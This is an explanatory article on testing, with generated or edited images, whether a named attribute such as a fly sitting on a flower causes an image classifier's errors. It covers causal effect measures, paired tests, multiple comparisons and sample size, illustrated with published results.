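# Generating images of a named attribute to test whether it causes model errors

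## Why a named error pattern needs an experiment

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "fly", "bee" or "plate". Its mistakes are rarely spread evenly, so a classifier with good average accuracy may still do badly on one recognisable kind of picture. An error slice is a group of inputs that share a feature and on which the model fails more often than usual. One way to find out what causes a slice is to describe the suspected feature in words, use an image generator to produce pictures with and without it, and check whether the errors appear and disappear with the feature.

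The right repair depends on whether the named attribute causes the errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that believes its driving software misses stop signs in snow. The company might pay for more test drives in snowy regions or delay its launch there. If snow has nothing to do with the failures, this effort is misplaced, and retraining the model on snowy scenes may even make it worse elsewhere.

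### The models involved

Such a test uses several kinds of model besides the classifier. A captioning model writes a short description of an image. A vision-language model is more general. It takes images and text together and answers in text, so a user can ask it whether the insect in a photograph is sitting on a flower. A text-to-image model produces a new image from a written prompt. An image editor changes an existing image according to an instruction, a new caption or a mask that marks the area to repaint.

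CLIP, a model from OpenAI, represents images and texts in a shared numerical space, where a photograph of a dog on a beach lies close to the words "a dog on a beach". The CLIP similarity score measures this closeness. Researchers in this area commonly use it to search photo collections and to discard generated images that do not match their prompt.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average error exceeds the average over all the data by more than a chosen threshold. This definition doesn't cover what the group's members have in common. Many search algorithms return only a set of images, so a person or another model then has to describe what they share. The result is a named attribute, a feature such as "on a flower" that is proposed as the reason for the errors. When the attribute is drawn from text descriptions of the images, the proposal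 is a caption-based hypothesis.

Language models now do much of this naming. In a system Zhang and colleagues built at Apple, a language model lists situations likely to cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model also captions regions of sample images, and a language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses.

### One slice, several explanations

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, studied a classifier that sometimes labels flies as bees. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. The misclassified pictures came from a text-to-image model, and the researchers gave them to a captioning model. One caption described a fly in focus on a yellow flower, against a blurred green background.

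The caption fits several explanations. The most obvious, which may well be right, is that the flower misleads the classifier. Bees are often photographed on flowers, so a network trained on such photographs could learn to treat petals as evidence for "bee".

One of them is framing. Close-up photos typically show a sharply focused insect against a blurred background, and they fill the frame with hair and colour bands that a more distant shot would lose. People probably take many insect close-ups at flowers, where the insect stays in one place for a moment. Flowers and close-up framing would then often appear in the same photos, and the framing alone could cause the errors.

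The insects themselves may also differ. Hoverflies are true flies, and the adults of many species feed on nectar and pollen. Some closely resemble bees, such as *Eristalis flavipes*, a North American species that looks like a bumblebee. A set of flies on flowers will therefore tend to contain more bee-like flies than a set of flies on window panes. If the classifier responds to the insect's body, it could make more errors on the flower images even if the flowers had no effect.

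The label on a real photograph may also be wrong. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 experts to check the 13,450 pictures of wild animals in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to measure accuracy. About 12% had the wrong label. In the "centipede" class, 60% did, and most of those showed millipedes or furry caterpillars. If a classifier correctly identified a bee that was labeled "fly", its answer would be counted as an error.

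Finally, the word "flower" may reflect how the captioning model describes images and have very little to do with the errors. Wiles and colleagues primed their captioning model with three sample captions that described the subject's position and its background or setting. A model primed this way will tend to mention what a fly is sitting on whether or not the classifier got the fly right. If flowers are common in insect pictures generally, they will be common in captions of the failures too. The flower might not even be in the image, because captioning models sometimes describe things that are absent. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) traces such hallucinated objects in vision-language models to spurious correlations.

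Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a flower might contribute to the error only in close-ups, or only when the fly on it already looks a little like a bee.

### Observing and intervening

A sensible first check is to collect new photographs of flies, sort them by whether they contain a flower, and compare the error rates. This would avoid mistakes from a captioning model that mentions flowers even when there are none. It would also test whether the slice exists, which is not certain.

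Johnson and colleagues ran this kind of check on hypotheses written by people. They showed 15 computer science students groups of images on which an object-recognition model often failed, and asked them to describe where the model did badly. The researchers then used CLIP to find photographs that fitted each description, confirmed the matches by hand and measured the model's accuracy on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object class as a whole. Of the 136 hypotheses with enough matching photographs, 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for groups found by the Domino search algorithm, 49% for groups found by the PlaneSpot algorithm and 35% for random selections of errors.

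A description that fitted its images well was no more likely to be correct. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images shown matched the description, only 60% of the hypotheses from the two algorithms were correct, about the same as their overall rate of 61%. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the algorithms look for errors, so they can return the failures within a group and leave out the members that the model handles well. For 75% of the algorithms' slices, at least one of the three students who saw the slice described a different group. This small study of one model and five kinds of object is good evidence against trusting a name just because it fits the images, but the 51% should not be applied to other settings.

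Even if the fly slice passes and the model really does label flies on flowers as "bees" more often, the framing or the hoverflies could still explain the errors, because new photographs of flies on flowers will also include more close-ups and more hoverflies. A larger sample would only measure the same mixture more precisely.

Much published work on classifier errors names a pattern without testing whether it causes the errors. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) labels an error a spurious correlation if the wrong answer and a correct label for the image commonly occur together. For example, a model labelled a photograph of a ski mask and mountains "ski", though no skis were visible. By this rule, spurious correlations account for up to 15% of leading models' errors on man-made objects. The rule is a practical way to sort thousands of mistakes, but applying it does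 not involve removing the mountains to see whether the model still answers "ski".

Zhang and colleagues use a stricter statistical check, which keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more likely as images match it more strongly. This filters out accidental groupings and false matches. But bee-like hoverflies could still produce this trend for "on a flower", even if the flowers themselves don't cause the errors.

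Two things that do not affect each other can still vary together because a third factor affects both. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and brightness at night, which both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light. Calling a correlation spurious is therefore a claim about causes.

The direct way to test whether an attribute causes errors is to add, remove or change it while trying to hold everything else fixed. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) introduces this idea with a hiring experiment in which university faculty assessed identical résumés under the name John or Jennifer. They were more likely to favour John. Only the name differed, so differences in qualifications could not explain the preference.

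*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) defines an intervention as changing a feature while keeping the others the same, except for those that the change itself affects. For example, if a yellow flower reflects yellow light onto a fly's underside, that light is part of the flower's effect. The fly's species should stay the same because the flower doesn't affect it.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned the comparison into a measure. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), a classifier f and an image I, the causal concept effect is

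CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here E stands for an average over images, and "do" means that someone sets the concept, regardless of what usually causes it. Without the "do", the formula would compare pictures that happen to contain flowers with pictures that don't, so the first average would also reflect whatever usually appears with flowers.

The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they changed only a bar's colour, the network's answer stayed the same, so the causal effect of colour was zero. Yet TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlations, gave colour a score of 1.0 on the same network. The strong association between colour and orientation in the data had made colour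 wrongly appear to drive the network's decisions.

Vision models are convenient for this kind of experiment because a researcher can run a classifier on as many images as needed and record every prediction. It is harder to make an image in which only the flower has changed.

### Generating a new image or editing an old one

The first option is to generate new images from two prompts, one for photographs of a fly and one for photographs of a fly on a flower. The images in the two sets are not paired. Pose, lighting and background vary from picture to picture, and the effect of the flower appears as a difference between the two sets' averages.

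This works well only if the unmentioned details vary in the same way in both sets, and they may not. A text-to-image model learned from photographs that people took, so a request for a flower may also produce a tighter close-up and a hoverfly. Goyal and colleagues warned of the same problem with an earlier kind of generator, which might add cars when asked for bicycles. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) call such side effects confounding shifts. They found that requests for plates produced almost only empty ones, whereas ImageNet's plates usually hold food. In the fly example, Wiles and colleagues found that adding a flower to the prompt made the bee error much more frequent. That result counts against the idea that the captioning model merely tended to mention flowers, but ruling out hoverflies as the cause would also require checking which flies the generator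 drew.

The other option is to edit an existing photograph, either by replacing the flower under a misclassified fly with a leaf or by adding a flower under a fly that the classifier gets right. If the edit leaves the species and the framing unchanged, a change in the classifier's answer suggests that the flower affects it. If the answer stays "bee" without the flower, the framing or the insect itself could still be the cause, and each needs a separate intervention.

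Changing only the intended attribute is hard. An edit that also changes something else is confounded, as when the editor redraws the insect's wings along with the petals. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes one safeguard, used when a text-guided editor changed the apparent sex of people in face photographs. After a first round of filtering, people judged whether the edit had succeeded and whether other features, such as hair colour, had stayed the same. Shukla warns that associations in a generator can affect such edits, for instance by adding makeup when the instruction concerns gender.

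The choice between the two methods also depends on the question. Shukla recounts the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals. In the fly example, a question about association is whether errors are more common when flies are on flowers. A question about intervention is what happens to the error rate when someone puts flies on flowers, which newly generated sets of images address. A counterfactual question is about one case, such as whether the classifier would have recognised this particular fly without the flower. Only an edited version of the same picture comes close to answering that.

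### A short history

Researchers were testing models on images with controlled changes before text-to-image models existed. From about 2018 they rendered objects in 3D software, which let them control pose and lighting, but the images often looked artificial or required a 3D model of each object. Others cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In 2019 Goyal and colleagues used a learned image generator to estimate causal effects. Around 2020 face generators became good enough for experiments on face analysis software, and some of those experiments contradicted conclusions drawn from observation. In 2022 text-to-image models let testers request almost any attribute in words. Text-guided editing of real photographs followed in 2023, and from 2024 automated agents began to propose attributes and test them with little human help. Related systems automate parts of this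 work. In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) have a language model write hypotheses about a classifier's decision rules, then measure each one's causal effect by changing images. *DEXTER* describes a method that, without training photographs, searches for prompts whose generated images strongly activate the classifier and uses those images to write a report on possible biases.

### The steps of the test

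1. Check on fresh photographs with reliable labels that the model really fails more often when the attribute is present.
2. State the hypothesis as one named attribute and write down the rival explanations.
3. Choose the comparison: what the base image (the one without the intervention) will show, and how many images the test needs.
4. Make the images, either by generating new ones with and without the attribute or by editing existing photographs.
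5. Remove images that lack the attribute or no longer show the right object, and look for changes that nobody asked for.
6. Run the classifier on both sets and compare its errors.
7. Find out how much the generator itself contributes. A null edit, which passes an image through the editor without asking for a relevant change, is one way; repeating the test with another generator or with real photographs is another.

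## Choosing the comparison and the number of images

The claim "sitting on a flower causes errors on flies" is too vague to test without specifying which errors count and what the fly would otherwise be sitting on. Both choices affect the size of the measured effect, so a tester should make them before generating any images.

### Differences and ratios

Take a class y, such as "fly", and an attribute A, such as "on a flower". Let r₁ be the share of images of y that the classifier f gets wrong when someone puts the attribute in, and r₀ the share it gets wrong when someone keeps the attribute out:

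r₁ = P(f(I) ≠ y | do(A = 1))

r₀ = P(f(I) ≠ y | do(A = 0))

The hypothesis predicts that r₁ is larger than r₀. The difference r₁ − r₀ is the number of extra errors per image, and the ratio r₁ / r₀ is the factor by which errors become more common. If the hypothesis names one wrong label ȳ, such as "bee", the same formulas apply with f(I) = ȳ in place of f(I) ≠ y.

The fly example shows that a large ratio can accompany a small difference. When Wiles and colleagues asked a text-to-image model for a fly, the classifier failed on 0.48% of the images. When they asked for a fly on a flower, it failed on 4.11%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points and a ratio of about 9. The share labelled "bee" rose from 0.0014% to 0.72%, a difference of only 0.7 points but a ratio of 497. Bee answers therefore made up about a fifth of the extra failures. In some of the others, the classifier may have named the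 flower.

A large ratio suggests a specific link between the attribute and the error, and can reveal a mistake too rare to notice otherwise. The difference is a better guide to how much harm the attribute does. In the same study, putting a crayfish in a net made the answer "chainlink fence" 3,721 times more common, but the classifier gave that answer for only 1.73% of the images. A red dot on a white envelope made "ping-pong ball" 72 times more common, and the classifier gave that answer for 75% of the envelopes.

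Ratios also depend heavily on the starting error rate. The classifier misclassified 8% of ImageNet's test photographs of flies but only 0.48% of generated images, perhaps because the generated flies are unusually typical. If a flower added the same 3.6 points to the 8%, the ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 9.

The measured effect also depends on the rule for counting errors. In their three main cases, Wiles and colleagues counted a failure only if none of the classifier's top three guesses was the true label or a closely related one. In 36 further cases, they looked only at the first guess. Either rule is reasonable, but a tester who tries both and reports the more striking result will overstate the effect.

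### What the attribute replaces

Wiles and colleagues compared images of flies on flowers with images of flies in general, some of which may already contain a flower. Suppose a share q of the baseline images has the attribute and fails at rate r₁, while the rest fail at rate r₀. The measured difference in failure rates is then (1 − q)(r₁ − r₀), which is smaller than the true difference, r₁ − r₀, and the measured ratio cannot exceed 1/q. If a fifth of the baseline flies sat on flowers, the ratio could be at most 5.

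The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to check published numbers. A ratio of 497 means that at most 0.2% of the baseline images could have shown flies on flowers that fail at the same rate as the requested ones. Either the plain prompt almost never produced a flower, or the flies it put on flowers differed from those in the requested set. Looking through a few hundred baseline images would help show which explanation is right.

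Asking for "no flower" avoids the overlap but leaves the alternative open, since the fly could be on a leaf, a window pane or someone's hand. Goyal and colleagues handle attributes with several possible values by comparing two of them at a time:

CaCE(a, b) = E[f(I) | do(C = a)] − E[f(I) | do(C = b)]

They also give a version that averages over all the other values. For the fly, a leaf is probably the best single alternative, because people photograph insects on leaves in much the same way as on flowers. A window pane would remove both the flower and the greenery, so any effect could come from either. Running both comparisons requires more images but would show whether the flower has an effect beyond that of having plants in the picture.

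### Effects on single images, and CaCE

When the test edits existing photographs, each photograph has its own before and after. In GIFT, Zablocki and colleagues call the change the individual causal effect (ICE). Let M(x) be 1 if the classifier assigns image x to the class of interest and 0 otherwise. Then

ICE(x) = M(x with A added) − M(x), if x lacks the attribute

ICE(x) = M(x) − M(x with A removed), if x has it

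CaCE is then the average over all the images:

CaCE = (sum of ICE(x) over all images) / (number of images)

In this form, which follows Goyal and colleagues, CaCE ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign shows whether the attribute makes the classifier more or less likely to choose the class. GIFT takes the absolute value of the sum because Zablocki and colleagues were working out unknown decision rules and didn't want the result to depend on which class was labelled 1. The result then ranges from 0, for no average effect, to 1, for an attribute that fully controls the decision.

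The unsigned CaCE tends to overstate small effects. Random changes in the classifier's answers rarely cancel exactly, and taking the absolute value of their average turns any chance deviation into a positive effect. With 200 images, of which 15% change class at random in either direction, the unsigned CaCE would be about 2% on average even if the attribute did nothing.

Both forms also let opposite changes cancel. If an edit moves 20 images into a class and 20 others out of it, CaCE is zero even though the edit changed 40 decisions. The two counts are worth reporting next to the average.

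CaCE measures changed decisions, which aren't necessarily errors. If a classifier's job is to detect purple objects, adding one should change its answer, and a high CaCE shows that it works. Even when the attribute shouldn't affect the answer, CaCE can differ from the change in accuracy. For example, adding a flower to 100 photographs of flies and 100 of bees might make the classifier call ten more of the flies "bee" but also correct ten bees it had mistaken for flies. The CaCE for the answer "bee" would be 10%, but overall accuracy would stay the same.

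A tester can measure errors by replacing M(x) with an indicator that equals 1 when the classifier is wrong. The average then becomes the difference in failure rates. If every image shows a fly and M(x) records the answer "bee", the signed CaCE is already the difference in the rate of that particular error.

The experimenter must also choose whether to record the classifier's decision or its confidence. Goyal and colleagues' definition allows either. In one of their examples, removing a person's glasses lowered the probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40, which would also change the decision. For another classifier and photograph, it fell from 0.94 to 0.92, and the decision stayed the same. Recording confidence reveals smaller effects with fewer images, but some of those effects will never cause a mistake.

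In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) extend CaCE to gradual changes in one image. They gradually raise the setting that controls how strongly an image editor follows its instruction, record the classifier's output at each step and average the size of the changes. To check for chance effects, they shuffle the order of the steps 10,000 times and compare the results. In an example with cats and dogs, changing the fur colour had a significant effect on all three classifiers, but it changed the predicted animal only for the two trained on data where colour and species were correlated. Changing the background also had a significant effect on all three but never changed the prediction.

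Gradual edits can also catch effects that a single before-and-after comparison would miss. Penzel and Denzler imagine an age classifier whose estimate for a young person rises as their hair changes from brown to grey, then falls as it turns white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown hair with white hair would suggest that hair colour has no effect.

### Adding and removing

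CaCE combines images that gain the attribute with images that lose it, but the effect can differ between the two groups. Zablocki and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects red metal objects. Removing the red objects from a picture changes the classifier's answer, but adding a red object that isn't metal does not. If the two groups were the same size, and removal changed 60% of the decisions while addition changed none, CaCE would be 30%, which is not the effect in either group.

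Adding a flower under a correctly classified fly tests whether the flower is enough to cause an error in that image, while removing the flower from under a misclassified fly tests whether the error depended on it. If a classifier confuses flies with bees only when a hairy fly sits on a flower, removing the flower would have a large effect on the misclassified images, but adding one would have little effect on images of ordinary flies. The results for adding and removing should therefore appear separately.

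*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) bases its explanations on the first question, using a measure called the probability of sufficiency. For a flower, this is the probability that adding one to a photograph would cause an error, given that the photograph has no flower and the classifier gets it right. In the paper's example, a classifier judged two people to be young. Adding glasses changed neither judgement, but changing the man's hair colour was sufficient for the classifier to judge him "old".

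### A worked example with paired images

In a hypothetical example, a tester runs the classifier on 200 photographs of flies without flowers, uses an image editor to put a flower under each fly, and runs the classifier again on the edited photographs.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 150 | 24 | 174 |
| Wrong before the edit | 6 | 20 | 26 |
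| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 174 out of 200 (87%) to 156 out of 200 (78%). The failure rate rises by 9 points, from 13% to 22%, a ratio of about 1.7. The probability of sufficiency is 24 out of 174, or about 14%.

To see whether chance could explain the drop, the tester can use the McNemar test, a standard test for yes-or-no results that come in pairs. It ignores the 170 photographs on which the result stayed the same, because they don't favour either version. If the edit had no overall effect, each of the other 30 would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 30 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 6:

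p = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,6)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0014

Here C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs out of 30. Chance alone would produce such a split about once in 700 tests.

This is the exact form of the test, and it is more cautious than necessary. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of cases where there is no effect. The exact version's false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses more real effects than it has to. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and here it gives p ≈ 0.0009.

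A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the effect might be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for comparing two language models on the same questions, and they work equally well for one classifier on two versions of the same photograph. Let d be the change for each photograph: 1 for a new error, −1 for a corrected one and 0 otherwise. Then

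standard error = √(variance of d / number of photographs)

In the example this is 2.7 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 4 to 14 points.

### Why pairing matters

Suppose the tester had instead generated 200 images of flies and, separately, 200 images of flies on flowers, and had found the same failure rates of 13% and 22%. No image in the first set would have a partner in the second, so the analysis would have to be unpaired:

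standard error = √(r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀ + r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of images in the two sets. The effect is the same size, but the evidence for it is weaker. The standard error is now 3.8 points, the interval runs from about 2 to 16 points, and a standard test of two proportions gives p ≈ 0.018.

Some flies are hard to recognise with or without a flower, for instance because they are blurred or partly hidden. An unpaired test may by chance put more of these flies in one set, but a paired test includes each of them on both sides, which removes most of this variation. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference whenever scores on the two sides tend to rise and fall together. In the fly example, pairing halves the variance, so an unpaired test would need about 400 images on each side to be as precise as 200 edited photographs.

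An unpaired test on edited photographs usually wastes information. Pairing unrelated generated images for analysis gives no benefit, because nothing links the two members of a pair. A paired analysis does suit generated images that share a source. Goyal and colleagues, for example, produced such pairs by giving their generator the same random starting values twice and changing only the concept.

Fisher's exact test is a common choice for unpaired comparisons with very few errors. Wiles and colleagues searched the web for 30 photographs of flies and 30 of flies on flowers. The classifier gave the label "bee" to none of the first group and two of the second. Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.49, so these photographs alone provide almost no evidence about whether flowers matter.

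A paired test can mislead if it edits only the photographs that the classifier got wrong. In the worked example, the classifier got 26 photographs wrong, and 6 of them became right after the edit. A tester who looked only at these would conclude that adding a flower fixes 23% of errors, when it actually makes the classifier worse. Almost any change to an image will correct some borderline mistakes, and a set that contains only mistakes cannot show new ones. The same problem affects tests that remove the flower from misclassified photographs. Including the photographs that the classifier gets right guards against this problem, and so does a null edit.

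### When some edits fail

Editors sometimes leave out the attribute they were asked for. If a share s of the edits shows it, then

measured effect = s × (effect where the edit worked) + (1 − s) × (effect of failed edits)

Suppose only 90% of the edited flies in the example sit on a flower, and the failed edits have no effect. The 18 extra errors then all come from the 180 photographs where the edit worked, so the effect in those photographs is 9 / 0.9 = 10 points. Statisticians make the same correction in clinical trials when some patients never take the drug.

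The second assumption can easily be wrong, because a failed edit might smear the fly and cause an error without adding a flower. If failed edits raised the failure rate by 20 points, they would account for 2 of the 9 points, and the effect of a successful edit would be 7.8 points. It is therefore better to check each image and count the failed edits separately. The person or model that checks them should not see the classifier's answers, which could influence which edits pass. The corrected figure also applies only to the kinds of photographs that the editor can handle. If the editor fails mostly on distant flies, the 10 points apply mainly to close-ups.

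Weak edits can make an effect look much smaller than it is. Goyal and colleagues pasted objects into pictures of bathrooms and showers, so they knew an object's true effect on their classifier, which was 0.69 in one case. Their estimate was 0.35 when they passed existing pictures through their 2019 generator and 0.65 when they generated new pairs. The first estimate was probably lower because the generator often failed to add or remove the object fully when it rebuilt an existing picture. The method did better on faces, where its estimate for blonde hair was 0.51, against 0.52 from a stronger image editor.

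Newly generated images have a similar problem. Wiles and colleagues found that their text-to-image model drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time, even for unambiguous prompts. That is three times the 0.48% failure rate they measured for generated flies, so in a class with an average rate of these mistakes, most of the apparent errors could be the generator's. If the mistakes are equally common in both sets of images, they cancel in the difference between the two error rates but still pull the ratio of the rates towards 1.

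### Several images from one source

A tester with only 40 photographs might edit each one five times, with different flowers, to get 200 pairs. These contain less information than 200 pairs from different photographs, because a fly that looks like a bee on one flower will probably look like a bee on another. If the results within a photograph have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 pairs give about as much information as 67 independent ones.

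Treating related images as independent makes the standard error too small. Miller measured this effect on language tests that have several questions about one text or the same question in many languages. On one reading test, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

The simplest remedy is to average the results for each photograph first and then analyse one number per photograph. There is also a version of the McNemar test for this situation, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses to compare patients' answers with their relatives' answers on several questions at once. For photograph k, let b be the number of edits that turn a right answer wrong, c the number that turn a wrong answer right, and n the number of edits. The test statistic is

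χ² = (Σ (b − c)/n)² / Σ ((b − c)/n)²

where both sums run over the photographs. With one edit per photograph this becomes the ordinary McNemar statistic, which is 18²/30 = 10.8 in the worked example.

Repeated edits of the same photograph still help by averaging out the editor's randomness. But they can't reduce the variation between photographs, so the benefit soon levels off. In Miller's example of a language model answering the same questions repeatedly, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. New photographs, if available, usually help more than repeated edits.

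Images generated from the same prompt also share a source. A thousand images from the prompt "a fly on a flower" give a precise result for that wording, but another wording might give a different one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses the same issue in questions to language models by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. A test that uses several descriptions of the same scene could likewise resample each scene together with all its descriptions.

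### Testing many attributes

Language models can propose dozens of attributes in a few seconds. If a tester tries 20 attributes that have no effect, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for 20 attributes and 0.001 for 50. The flower result, with p ≈ 0.0014 on the exact test, would be significant with 20 attributes but not with 50. The mid-p test gives 0.0009, which would be significant in both cases. The conclusion for 50 attributes therefore depends on the test, which is a good reason to choose it in advance.

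Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a comparison of five language models on the same 100 dental questions, first uses Cochran's Q to test whether the models differ at all, then compares pairs of models where relevant, using McNemar tests with Holm's correction. This design would also suit a photograph with several edited versions, such as a fly on a flower, on a leaf and on a window pane.

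Controlling the false discovery rate may be more practical when a system screens hundreds of attributes and people will check the best candidates anyway. This allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported findings.

The number of tests includes every comparison that could have been reported as the main result. An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong labels for each class, so some label will nearly always become more common after an edit. A tester who picks "bee" after seeing the results has in effect tested all 999. Trying several wordings for one attribute and keeping the best likewise counts as testing every wording.

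### Fresh images for the test

A hypothesis needs to be tested on different images from the ones that suggested it. If someone suspects flowers because they appear in many of the failures, counting flowers in those same failures adds no evidence. Wiles and colleagues generate new images for every caption they test, and Zablocki and colleagues test their edits on a validation set.

A final round with new images is useful when the search itself involves testing. Wiles and colleagues try each sentence of a caption separately, then shorten the most promising one by dropping adjectives. The version with the highest failure rate probably ranks first partly by luck, so a new batch of images will tend to give a lower and more accurate figure. The split should keep all versions of a photograph together, because otherwise edits of the same fly could help both to suggest the hypothesis and to confirm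 it.

### How many images, and what a null result means

The number of images depends on how small an effect the tester wants to detect and how often answers change at random. Suppose, as in the example, that the model's answers change between right and wrong on 15% of the photographs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point effect at the 5% significance level, a paired test needs about 145 photographs. It needs about 470 to detect a 5-point effect and about 1,300 to detect a 3-point effect. An unpaired test of the 9-point effect needs about 280 images in each group. A pilot with a few dozen photographs can roughly estimate how often answers change.

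For rare errors, the precision of the estimated ratio depends more on the number of errors than on the number of images. Wiles and colleagues kept generating images until the model had given 20 of them the wrong label they were looking for, which took 9.1 million images for Persian cats mistaken for snow leopards. With 20 errors in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly half to twice the estimate, so the ratio estimated at 497 could reasonably be anywhere from 270 to 920.

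Tests are often too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, many standard language test sets can't reliably detect the differences that papers report. If the fly test had used 40 photographs, a similar effect might have produced 5 new errors and 1 correction. The exact test gives p ≈ 0.22, and the 95% interval runs from a 2-point improvement in accuracy to a 22-point loss. It would be wrong to report that flowers have no effect, because the result is compatible with a serious problem.

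Wiles and colleagues checked 36 of their findings on web photographs, using up to 100 for each description. For 30 of the findings, the classifiers never gave the expected wrong label, with or without the attribute. The researchers explained this by the small number of photographs. Finding no errors in 100 photographs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. An error that occurs 0.72% of the time, as the bee mistake did on generated flowers, would not appear in about half of samples of 100.

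A null result is more convincing if the same procedure can detect a known effect. Goyal and colleagues checked this by changing the digit itself in pictures of handwritten digits, which should strongly affect a digit classifier. They measured an effect of 0.152 out of a possible 0.2, compared with 0.003 for a dummy attribute unrelated to the digits. In the fly test, a tester could replace the fly with a real bee and check that the classifier's answer changes.

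To argue that an attribute has no important effect, the tester should first decide how large an effect would be important, say 3 percentage points, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within 3 points of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes equivalence tests of this kind, with the bounds fixed in advance. If the model's answers change at random between right and wrong on 15% of the photographs, the test requires at least 640 photographs, even when new errors and corrections balance exactly.

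## Generating new images from paired prompts

Once a tester has chosen the comparison, the simplest way to make the images is to give a text-to-image model two prompts that differ in one phrase. Wiles and colleagues used this idea in a pipeline that starts from a class name and finds a short phrase that makes the classifier fail more often. They generated the images with Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and described the failures with Flamingo, DeepMind's captioning model. Their main experiments tested a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained on ImageNet.

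### From a class name to a phrase

The first prompt names only the class, as in "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The pipeline builds it from the class name and a broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The category, given in brackets, helps clarify ambiguous names such as "walking stick", which can mean a cane or an insect. The words "realistic photograph" discourage drawings and paintings. The classifier labels every image made from this prompt, and the share it gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.

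The pipeline can then cluster the failures, first by wrong label, so that flies labelled "bee" form their own group, and then by how similarly a pretrained network represents the images. This saves work because one caption can describe a whole cluster. Poor clustering may hide a real cause, but it shouldn't create a false one, since every caption must still pass a test on new images.

Next, Flamingo describes each failed image by continuing the baseline prompt, so that every caption names the true class. The pipeline cuts the captions into sentences and assembles one caption for the cluster. It starts with the sentence that Flamingo is most likely to produce across all the cluster's images, then adds the one that forms the most probable caption together with the first, and continues up to a set limit. For class y, the sentence chosen at step j is the s that maximises

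∏ P(s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁, s | x, y)

where P is the probability that Flamingo produces those sentences for image x, and the product runs over all the images in the cluster. Ideally, the caption would be the one that makes the images most probable, but that is hard to compute. The substitute assumes that all captions are equally likely in advance. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't generally true, so Flamingo's habits can influence which sentences come up.

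The text-to-image model then receives the finished caption as a prompt, and the classifier labels the new images. If the classifier mislabels these images more often than the baseline images, something in the caption contributes to the errors.

The fly caption contained four candidate explanations, which were the blurred background, the sharp focus on the fly, the yellow flower and the green background. The pipeline adds each sentence separately to the baseline prompt and measures the failure rate again. It then tries dropping adjectives from the most promising version, which is how "it is on a yellow flower" became "it is on a flower". Because the explanations are ordinary text, a person can also write a different one and test it the same way.

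### Results for the ResNet-50

Wiles and colleagues picked three classes at random and chose one wrong label to investigate for each. The last column shows how many images it took to collect 20 with that wrong label.

| Class and wrong label | Prompt | Any failure | Chosen wrong label | Images generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "snow leopard" | Class only | 0.11% | 0.00022% | 9.1 million |
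| | "the background is green" | 0.64% | 0.0032% | 625,000 |
| Fly, "bee" | Class only | 0.48% | 0.0014% | 1.4 million |
| | "it is on a flower" | 4.11% | 0.72% | 2,800 |
| Crayfish, "chainlink fence" | Class only | 0.93% | 0.00047% | 4.3 million |
| | "it is in a net" | 6.31% | 1.73% | 1,200 |

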